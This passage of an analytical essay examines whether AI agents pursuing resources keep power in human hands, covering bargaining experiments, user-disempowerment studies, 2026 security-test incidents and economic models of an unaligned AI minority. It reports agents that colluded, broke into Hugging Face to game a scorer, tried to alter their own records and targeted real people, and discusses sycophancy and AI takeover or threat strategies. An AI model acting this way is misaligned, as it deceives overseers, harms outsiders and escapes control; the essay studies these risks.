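Taylor's argument holds only if the AI systems best at gaining power gain it for humans. Nobody can test this yet on the scale she had in mind. But people already use AI agents to haggle, draft personal messages and look for weaknesses in software, and researchers have started to record what the agents do and who benefits.

### Who gets the better deal

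*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In December 2025, 69 employees each got a $100 budget and talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then advertised the goods, made offers and closed deals, and the employees couldn't intervene. Afterwards, the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

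The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. But participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

Anthropic also secretly ran a second experiment. It held four parallel versions of the market with the same people and goods, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.

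| | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, and having Haiku as an agent instead of Opus cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of that on each deal. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Users couldn't easily have made up for a weaker model with tougher instructions, because telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices these users had set.

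Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the disadvantage itself. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a modest real preference. Still, these participants saw their results from all four markets. Someone who uses an agent in ordinary life sees only the deal it made, so a disadvantage would be even harder to notice.

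The sums can be much larger when agents bargain over a house, where a gap of a few per cent is a lot of money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated bargaining over electronics, vehicles and property, with no human users. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides, buyers got an average discount of 6.1%. Compared with that baseline, buyers with one of three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with one of the weaker models received 7% to 14% less. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

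Some of the losses came mostly from the agents' own behaviour, not the other side's skill. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. Some told the seller their budget when it was above the retail price, and the seller then raised its offer towards the budget. A user who gave an agent a larger budget could therefore end up paying more for the same product.

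Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a larger simulated market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. They measured what a customer gained from a purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the order's value to the customer, set at twice its average price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. Suppose a customer wants a meal that usually costs $20, at a restaurant with live music. If the agent buys one for $18, the customer gains $22. If it pays $18 at a restaurant without music, the customer loses $18.

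When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents a shortlist of three well-matched businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible gain for customers. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better or cheaper product. Fake awards and reviews won extra business from some of the weaker models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

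Bansal and colleagues attribute these losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. Their experiment could hardly have revealed misaligned incentives, because they told each customer's agent to get the most for the customer and gave it no one else to serve. A harder test would use a shopping agent whose provider earned a commission from sellers.

These experiments support Taylor's second step on a small scale, since people gained from having an agent pursue money and goods for them. They also show why her third step is about the most effective pursuit, because people whose Haiku agents were working for them still did worse than people with Opus.

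### What the help does to the user

A user can benefit from every deal and still lose control of their own decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their view.

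The empowerment experiments measured almost the reverse. They counted what a person could do and ignored how the person chose, while Sharma and colleagues ignore how many options a person has. By their definition, a prisoner can be empowered when a millionaire is not. Relying on an AI isn't disempowering in itself either. Someone who relies on GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars, but they can still go where they want.

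The researchers couldn't see what users truly valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment wasn't relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, usually because Claude agreed with something it should have questioned. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this rating. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a cautious figure for a popular chatbot, that would be 76,000 a day.

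The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use. In some of the relationship conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to someone they were attracted to, and Claude wrote the messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

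Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual harm, and found evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because they include only people who realised what had happened and mentioned it to Claude.

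The ratings are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of humans and found that more than 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, so this measure treats "moderate" as close enough to "severe".

A second dataset covers more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the rise came from new models, users becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or a change in who leaves ratings.

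Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user had acted against their own values. It was above average when a user had come to believe something false. People seem to rate an assistant lower for this kind of harm only if they notice it, and someone with a new false belief usually hasn't noticed.

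This matters for training, because developers often decide what to reward using a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement. For each prompt, they had Claude write up to 32 answers and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one. This made little difference to how often the chosen answer was disempowering, so the preference model didn't strongly favour such answers, but it didn't discourage them either.

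*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compares assistants from several developers, using language models to simulate users and grade the replies on six kinds of behaviour that affect people's agency. The assistants' support for agency was low to moderate, and it didn't improve consistently as models became more capable. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, the area that may matter most for long-term control. Because the users are simulated, the benchmark doesn't measure how the replies affect real people.

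### What the agents in the 2026 incidents were after

In the bargaining experiments and in everyday chats, the AI mostly did what its user asked, though sometimes badly. In several security tests in summer 2026, agents did things nobody had asked for.

The largest case began in early July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI to study what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

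The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They had worked out what the correct answers would be, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had found them, a check OpenAI wasn't running. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

Along the way, the agents collected passwords and administrator access, built shared tools and looked for ways to change the records of their own actions, all of which would help with almost any goal. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. The agents did none of this for OpenAI, which wanted an accurate measure of their skill and would have got a worthless one if they had succeeded.

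Many agents also worked for each other's benefit, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would help the others. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it, though some may have done so only briefly. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, an online discussion of METR's findings, mentions one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

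These numbers don't measure how often agents in general would behave like this. METR studied only the agents that had found the group, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Its investigators had six days on site and relied on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that is important to its conclusions. One participant in the online discussion criticised OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

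Later in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. It ran 122 attempts at hacking challenges, and in ten of them, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI tested seven models and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to these two. In one run, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer.

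As in the Hugging Face case, the agents were trying to complete the challenge they had been given, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says that the attempts failed, that AISI knows of no harm, and that it isn't sure how far the model recognised that the people were real. If Mythos 5 took them for part of the exercise, it misjudged where the test ended, but if it knew they were real, it was willing to harm outsiders to finish a task.

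The 8% figure also can't be applied to an agent that books flights or manages someone's savings, because it comes from agents that were told to hack and had fewer safeguards than the public versions. But the problem extends beyond these two cases. METR has documented 44 incidents involving the agents of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In some, the agent went against what its user wanted, and in others it escaped from a test or made up its results.

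### Cheating on a test or seeking power

These incidents could be misdirected attempts to finish a task, or early examples of the power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Most of what METR found about the agents' aims fits the first explanation better. The agents sought access to Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. Whenever their reasoning showed why they sought to alter their own records, the purpose was to fool the scorer, not to hide from people. Agents seeking power for its own sake would have had a reason to protect their own runs, but many risked theirs and some crashed.

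Wanting to finish a task doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, though, because an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have given it up to help others. METR describes a general inclination among the agents to help their "peers", and this should worry anyone who relies on Taylor's argument. If AI systems working for different people are inclined to help each other in ways that harm those people, the power they gather may not stay divided among their users.

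The two readings are also similar, since Omohundro's chess robot is only trying to do its task too. It is dangerous because more money and computing power would always help it play better chess. A passing score is a much smaller goal, and an agent that has one may have no further use for the access it gained. How dangerous such agents are therefore depends on how far extra resources would keep helping them reach their goals. Christiano's concern is that small goals could turn into large ones, so that a system trained to collect reward over 50 minutes might go on to pursue it over 50 years. On either reading, these agents were good at acquiring information and access, and they didn't acquire them for their principal.

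Experiments could help distinguish between the readings. Researchers could give the same models tasks that they know are solvable, or tell them truthfully that nobody will check how they found the answer. If the agents are only trying to get a good score, most of the unauthorised activity should stop. Researchers could also let an agent pass its test and then leave valuable access available to it. If the agent took that access, or kept access it no longer needed, that would support the second reading.

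Training records would also help explain the attack on Hugging Face. If developers had accidentally rewarded the agents for cheating on broken tasks, the attack could be a larger version of a habit they learned in training. This explanation would be less plausible if the agents had never been rewarded for cheating, or if they gathered access when there was no score to improve.

METR couldn't settle the matter, partly because it couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data after serious incidents, The Decoder reports.

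## How fast could a small handicap erode the human share?

Suppose developers fix these faults in nearly every AI system, so that systems working for people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, humans keep their 99%. But human-controlled systems might gain slightly less from each unit of resources than the unaligned AI does, or their owners might spend some of the proceeds. A small handicap like this can reduce the human share very little or to almost nothing, depending mostly on whether it applies once or every year.

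### Two growth rates

The simplest model gives each side a steady growth rate. After *T* years, humans hold

99 × e^(−Δ*T*)

units for every unit the AI holds. Here *e* is about 2.72, and Δ is the AI's growth rate minus the humans' growth rate. The two sides are equal when Δ*T* reaches 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, so parity comes after 4.6/Δ years.

If the AI's resources double every year, its growth rate in this formula is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. If human resources grow 10% more slowly, they take a little over 13 months to double, and parity comes after 66 years. If both sides instead earn the same return but humans consume 5% of what they own each year, parity comes after about 90 years.

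| Handicap on the human side | Δ | AI's share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% more slowly | 0.007 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 663 |
| Grows 10% more slowly | 0.069 | 2.0% | 24% | 91% | 66 |
| Consumes 5% a year | 0.051 | 1.7% | 12% | 63% | 90 |

People would get little warning in the early years. With the 10% handicap, humans would be about 500 times richer after a decade than at the start, and the AI would still have only 2% of the total.

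Faster growth erodes the human share sooner if the human side grows more slowly than the AI, but not if it consumes a fixed fraction of its resources each year. If the AI's resources doubled every month, a human side that grew 10% more slowly would drop to parity with the AI in 66 months, because it loses ground with each doubling. A human side that consumed 5% of its resources a year would still take 90 years.

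Growth might also stop before humans lose most of their share. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. With yearly doubling and the 10% handicap, the two sides together would be using all of the Sun's output after about 49 years, when the AI held about 23%. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects that building enough in space to capture that output would take centuries at least. If it took 300 years, the 10% handicap would still leave the AI with about 23%, because the number of doublings would be the same. But if humans consumed 5% a year for 300 years, they would be left with about 0.002%.

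### Paying once or paying every year

In his 2019 essay, Christiano expected a more patient AI to gain only a one-time advantage. Suppose humans hold 99 units of resources and devote a tenth of them to the long-run future, while the AI holds one unit and devotes all of it. The AI's share of that future then rises from 1% to about 9%, because its one unit competes with only 9.9 human units. He is right if everyone claims the lasting resources at once and nobody can take them afterwards. For example, each side might launch probes at distant galaxies in proportion to its spending and keep whatever its probes reach.

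In an earlier essay, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) imagines an economy where the loss compounds, because whoever controls resources this year also controls what those resources produce next year. People who care mainly about the future reinvest everything, while others spend some of what they have. The spenders' share falls until extremely patient owners hold the great majority of resources, after which the shares stay stable.

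Impatience could therefore cut the human share by 8 points or to almost nothing, depending on how saving is spread among humans. Suppose the owners of a tenth of human resources save everything, and the owners of the rest consume 5% a year. Humanity's total spending starts out only slightly lower than if everyone consumed 5%, but after 100 years the AI holds just under 9% instead of 63%. Its share never rises above 9.2%, because the savers' resources grow as fast as the AI's. By year 100, the savers also own about 95% of human resources.

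For this to work, the savers have to be as patient as the AI, which may not want to buy anything for a million years. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a milder version of the same advantage. Hedge fund managers get rich by taking a cut of their clients' money, so an automated fund that took no cut would beat them even if it invested no better.

Caution can also open a gap. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point to the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Take a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. A gambler who follows the rule stakes 20% of their wealth each time and typically grows about 2% richer per bet. One who stakes 10% typically grows about 1.5% richer, so a human side that played this safe against a rival that followed the rule would typically lose its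 99-to-1 lead after about 900 bets. A gambler who stakes half their wealth typically grows about 3% poorer per bet.

### What the alignment tax consists of

The 10% handicap could come from the alignment tax, which is what people give up by using aligned AI. Some of that loss happens only once. If people hold their systems back for a year of safety tests and gain nothing while the rival AI's resources double, its share goes from 1% to 2% and stays there.

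Other handicaps recur. Monitoring takes computing power, waiting for a person's approval takes time, and an aligned system will turn down some profitable plans because they are illegal or would hurt someone. It also has to find out what its principal wants, while an unaligned system already has its goal. In the grid experiment by Du and colleagues, the empowerment assistant took more than twice as many steps as the one that knew the person's goal.

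A recurring 10% loss of output can slow growth by more than 10%, because machines wear out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, depreciate by 30% a year. Suppose each unit of resources produces one new unit a year while 0.3 units wear out. The growth rate is then 0.7, which doubles resources about every year. An aligned system that produces 10% less has a growth rate of 0.6, which is about 14% lower. With that gap of 0.1, parity comes after 46 years, instead of the 66 it would take if the growth rate were only 10% lower.

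Developers can measure parts of the tax, such as how much a safety method lowers a model's test scores or raises its computing bill, but it's hard to infer Δ from these measurements. A model that scores 2% lower on a coding test might earn as much as before, or it might lose every contract to a slightly better rival. In Anthropic's market experiment, the weaker agents cost their users about an eighth of the price on each deal. An aligned system equally far behind its rival might cost its owner about as much.

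A more direct test would give two copies of one model, one with safeguards and one without, the same amount of money in a simulated market. Researchers could let both copies reinvest their profits over many rounds and compare how fast their money grew. The result would still depend on how closely the market resembled a real one and on whether it included penalties for fraud.

### Closing the gap

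Alignment methods that handicap AI less reduce Δ. If researchers halved the 10% handicap, parity would take 133 years instead of 66. Keeping the unaligned AI small at the start helps less in the long run. Starting it with a thousandth of a unit instead of one unit would delay parity by only a century, to 166 years.

Governments could also cancel the 10% handicap by taxing the AI's resources at just under 7% a year. Trammell and Patel, who want to limit inequality among people, propose a steep tax on large holdings of capital. They also suggest making individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth, as US law requires charitable foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year.

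Both measures would backfire against an unaligned AI if only humans obeyed them. The human savers in the earlier example limit the AI to 9%, and a tax that moved their money to people who spend it would remove that protection. If the AI also had to follow a 5% spending rule, it would lose its advantage over humans who consume 5%. But Trammell and Patel note that owners might meet such a rule by spending on things close to investment, such as research. A flat consumption tax, which they consider the least distorting, would collect nothing from an AI that doesn't consume.

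Enforcement would be difficult because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. Trammell and Patel reckon that if capital earns 100% a year and the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital within a year. Owners might also move machines to international waters or into space, where no country collects taxes.

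Beren would rather prevent competing populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially, while allowing agents that carry out short tasks for people. He sees little economic reason to build such independent systems. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* thought companies would race to build agents that pursue long-term goals, just as they prefer employees who can. Beren expects some systems to escape human control eventually and relies on aligned AI to keep them from gathering much power, which a large alignment tax would also make harder.

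### Is owning the capital enough?

Most people live mainly off their work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, wages might fall below what a person needs to live on, and humans' economic power would then depend on what they own. Christiano, Trammell and Patel, and Beren disagree about how long that ownership would last and who would benefit.

Christiano expected ownership to become more durable. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital today receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages. Governments tax that income, and when the owner dies, the money passes to people with somewhat different values. He attributed most of these losses to the fact that people are the world's most important resource and nobody can control the next generation. With machine workers, someone who had 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of the workers and collect their earnings.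 The owner could also appoint a machine manager that shared the owner's values and never died.

Whoever held resources shortly after AI reached human level might hold them for a very long time. This would help humans only if they still held most resources at that point. Christiano warned that the transition could also shift a great deal of influence to machines with alien values, without any single disaster.

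Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion through the economics of inequality. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. So when the rich accumulate more capital than workers can use, the return on capital falls and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. Robots that can do everything a worker does would stay useful however many there were. Capital's share would then rise towards 100%, and nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to the heirs who saved most.

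Few people would be in that group. In the United States, the wealthiest 1% own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everybody saved at the same rate, income inequality might settle at 0.95 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63. Humans could therefore keep 99% of the world's resources while most people owned almost none of them.

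Their argument is about human heirs, but the qualities they expect to be rewarded are patience, a well-judged appetite for risk, and the ability to commit to a plan for generations. An AI with alien values could have all three and would lack only the initial fortune. In a comment under the essay, a co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that AI systems would end up owning the capital and the human share would fall to roughly zero.

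The commenter relied on Beren, who compares humans to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The landowners had most of the capital and ran the government, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, many built by newcomers who reinvested their own profits. Landowners couldn't buy a piece of everything, because nobody could identify all the promising firms in advance. They also didn't know enough about manufacturing to charge each factory owner the full value of the land. Beren expects AI systems to benefit in the same way from their human investors' ignorance.

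Beren argues that humans could lose their majority even if only a small part of their holdings passed to AI systems in each round of investment. If they lost 1% of their holdings each round, their share would fall from 99% to half after 68 rounds. He thinks established owners in practice capture less than half of the value in each round, and at that rate humans would lose their majority in a single round. Faster growth would bring the rounds closer together. He still expects most people to become much richer in absolute terms.

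Christiano had considered such leaks in 2014 and asked who would collect the lost value. If lucky strangers do, being a lucky stranger is one more investment, and an owner with 1% of the world's resources can own 1% of the strangers. This answers Beren only if the strangers are AI systems that people can own. The lost value then moves from one human to another, instead of leaving human hands for good as it would with an independent AI. A reader of Beren's essay similarly argued that the aristocrats would probably have kept most of their capital if they had owned 90% of the total and 90% of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them.

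So the two sides disagree mainly about the size of the alignment tax and how many AI systems will work for themselves. Beren's history can't settle this, because no landowner had a factory manager who wanted only what the landowner wanted. It also isn't clear how badly the landowners did. Some readers noted that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, and others answered that this average leaves out the families who lost everything to revolution or land reform.

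Beren also doubts that owners would control what they owned. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would work faster in industries that people barely understood. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* said he had very little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, but they generally served his interests anyway. His experience is good evidence about companies whose managers are human and answer to human courts, but weaker evidence about a company where every manager and auditor is an AI.

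Other critics reject the premises. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology writer Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI dominates everything while property laws stay the same. Beren's scenario also assumes peace, though he adds that AI systems would have a reason to join forces against humans who confiscated everything they earned. In the growth model, too, the AI can gain on humans only by earning or saving more than they do, not by taking what they own.

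## Could a minority with alien values win by threats, recklessness or persuasion?

If an AI with 1% of the world's resources can frighten or persuade humans into giving up the rest, it doesn't have to earn or save more than they do. Several of the eleven failures on Christiano's 2019 list involve strategies like these, which a human majority either can't copy or wouldn't want to.

### Bodies that need air and food

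An aligned AI has to keep the people it serves alive, because they want to live and because it needs them to work out what they want. An AI that only wants paperclips has nobody to protect. Christiano pointed out that it could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, a threat that humans can't make in return.

They could make a different threat, because machines need power stations and chip factories. Christiano didn't know which side's needs would make it more vulnerable, but he saw a deeper asymmetry between their goals. "Do what this person wants" is a simple description of a goal only while the person is there to consult, so killing the person also destroys the goal, whereas a paperclip machine's goal could survive in any backup copy.

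The extreme remedy would be to put some people in cold storage and revive them later. Christiano thought this would work but that most people would hate it. He also thought it would almost certainly never be necessary.

### Half of everything, or nothing

Christiano also imagined a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. He had no strong view on how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being "a big deal". Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this kind of threat, because nobody in her game can destroy the prize.

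Count the whole future as 100 units. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50. If it refuses, and *p* is the chance that the minority carries out its threat, the majority can expect 99 × (1 − *p*) units. Giving in is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 49/99, or about 49.5%. Smaller demands are harder to refuse:

| Units the minority demands | Units the majority keeps if it gives in | Giving in is better if *p* is above |
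|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 49.5% |
| 90 | 10 | 89.9% |

A minority that cares only about its own share has no reason to carry out the threat once the majority has refused, because it would lose its one unit and gain nothing. So it has to commit itself in advance, perhaps by giving the trigger to a program that nobody can stop. It then gets 50 units if the majority gives in and nothing otherwise. On average, that is better than keeping its one unit if the majority gives in more than 2% of the time.

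The majority has the same weapons and could commit itself in the same way to demand half of the minority's unit. But it would risk 99 units to gain half of one, which makes sense only if the minority gives in at least 99.5% of the time.

A majority that decides case by case will give in whenever *p* looks high enough, so the minority has a reason to raise *p*. If the minority knows that the majority always refuses, it would give up one unit by committing itself and get nothing in return. The policy has to be almost unbreakable, though. If the majority gave in one time in twenty, a threat would still earn the minority an average of 2.5 units, more than the one it gave up.

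A policy of refusing is also risky, because a rival might misjudge the majority and carry out its threat. If a majority known to give in would always be threatened, the policy is better as long as the chance of this disaster is below 49.5%. The threshold for *p* was the same, but *p* was the chance of disaster once someone had already made a threat. Here the chance also depends on whether anyone makes a threat, which the policy makes less likely.

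No policy deters a rival that would be happy with a barren universe. Wei Dai mentioned people who want to end suffering by ending all life, and might build an AI to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

Wei Dai also described a way to cheat an AI that copies its rivals' beliefs, as Taylor's recipe for unknown priors in effect requires. A rival looks for a claim that the user's AI can't ask its user about and that, if true, would make the rival likely to win a war. The rival makes itself firmly believe the claim, waits for the user's AI to do the same, and then offers peace on harsh terms. The user's AI accepts because it now expects to lose a war. Christiano wasn't sure he had understood the example, but he repeated that an aligned AI would use its rival's methods instead of watching and copying the rival. The trick would then work only if those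 methods led to the false belief.

### Risks that others refuse to take

A technology might double its user's resources but have a 10% chance of destroying the world. If only a minority with 1% of all resources uses it, that minority's share grows to about 2%. Allowing for the risk, it can expect about 1.8% of the future instead of 1%.

The majority could split into 99 groups and copy this, as in Taylor's proof. But if all 100 players each took a separate 10% risk of destroying the world, it would have about one chance in 38,000 of surviving. Copying a rival's investments works because each player bears its own losses, whereas here every player also bears the losses caused by the others.

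An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has even less to lose. It might prefer a takeover attempt with a 5% chance of success to certain deletion. This could help humans, since most such attempts would fail, and people would get a warning while AI systems were still weak enough to contain.

Christiano didn't think recklessness was a big deal overall, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. His argument is no reassurance about rivals who would kill everyone deliberately.

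The majority might also refuse to copy a strategy because it is cruel. Wei Dai suggested that the most efficient way for an AI to gain resources might involve creating huge numbers of simulated minds that suffer, and that an unaligned AI might choose such a method because humans wouldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible.

### Goals that can be written down

A minority with alien values may also find it easier to coordinate than the human side does. Two AI systems whose goals are written down could, in principle, inspect each other's goals and build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of both. People can't do this, partly because they haven't finished working out what they want, so the human side might waste resources on quarrels that its rivals avoid.

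People have governments, courts and treaties for settling quarrels. One commenter on Christiano's essay thought he was too optimistic about these, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. AI agents may not need a formal merger to join forces, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without one.

### Stopping what you can't copy

Christiano's main answer to all these strategies was that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. In the bargaining game, a majority that would otherwise give in should be willing to spend up to 49 of its 99 units on disarming the minority, but it has to find the minority in time.

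One commenter compared the problem to a duel in which a gunfighter plans to copy his opponent. By the time he learns that the winning strategy is to shoot first, he has been shot. The commenter believed that, with current technology, a group that wanted to destroy humanity would probably succeed with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources, especially if it stayed hidden. He gave no calculation for this figure. Another reader pointed out that the majority doesn't have to wait and imitate. But to match a surprise attack, the majority would have to attack first, and humans can't attack a rival they don't know about.

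How much this matters depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as how much each side has to invest to win. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe of how the balance changes as both sides invest more. They found wide variation across military scenarios, with missiles likely to favour the attacker. Biology may also favour the attacker, because even a very good AI model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. In such a field, defenders with 99 times the attacker's resources might still lose.

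Computer security looks better for a large defender, at least in theory. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) analyses AI attackers that are creative enough to make every attempt different. If a system has three layers of defence that each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A thousand identical attempts might all fail at the same layer, but a thousand independent ones have a 63% chance of at least one success. A fourth such layer reduces that chance to about 10%, and the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to raise it to 63% again.

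A majority with far more resources should win that race if it can keep adding layers that fail independently. Some systems, such as web services open to the internet, start with fewer layers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also notes that there are already more security holes than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so cheap AI labour could do a lot of damage before defenders catch up. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side has the overall advantage is very useful, since the aim is to shift the balance towards defence either way.

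Defenders may also hold back because an aligned AI works for people who have to obey the law. If a rogue system had spread to thousands of privately owned computers, the quickest way to stop it might be to break into all of them, but a company whose AI did so could be prosecuted. The threat of prosecution would not restrain an unaligned AI. The majority's power to stop a minority therefore depends less on its 99 units than on whether governments will quickly authorise someone to act.

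### Do majorities act together?

Governments and AI companies made several attempts to coordinate in late 2026. In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

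By December, the accord had some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as the agents in the summer's security tests had done. Board committees would "aim to" review compliance by the end of January too.

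The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks were meant to cover testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The channel is most relevant here because a hidden rival stops being dangerous once someone finds it and tells the others.

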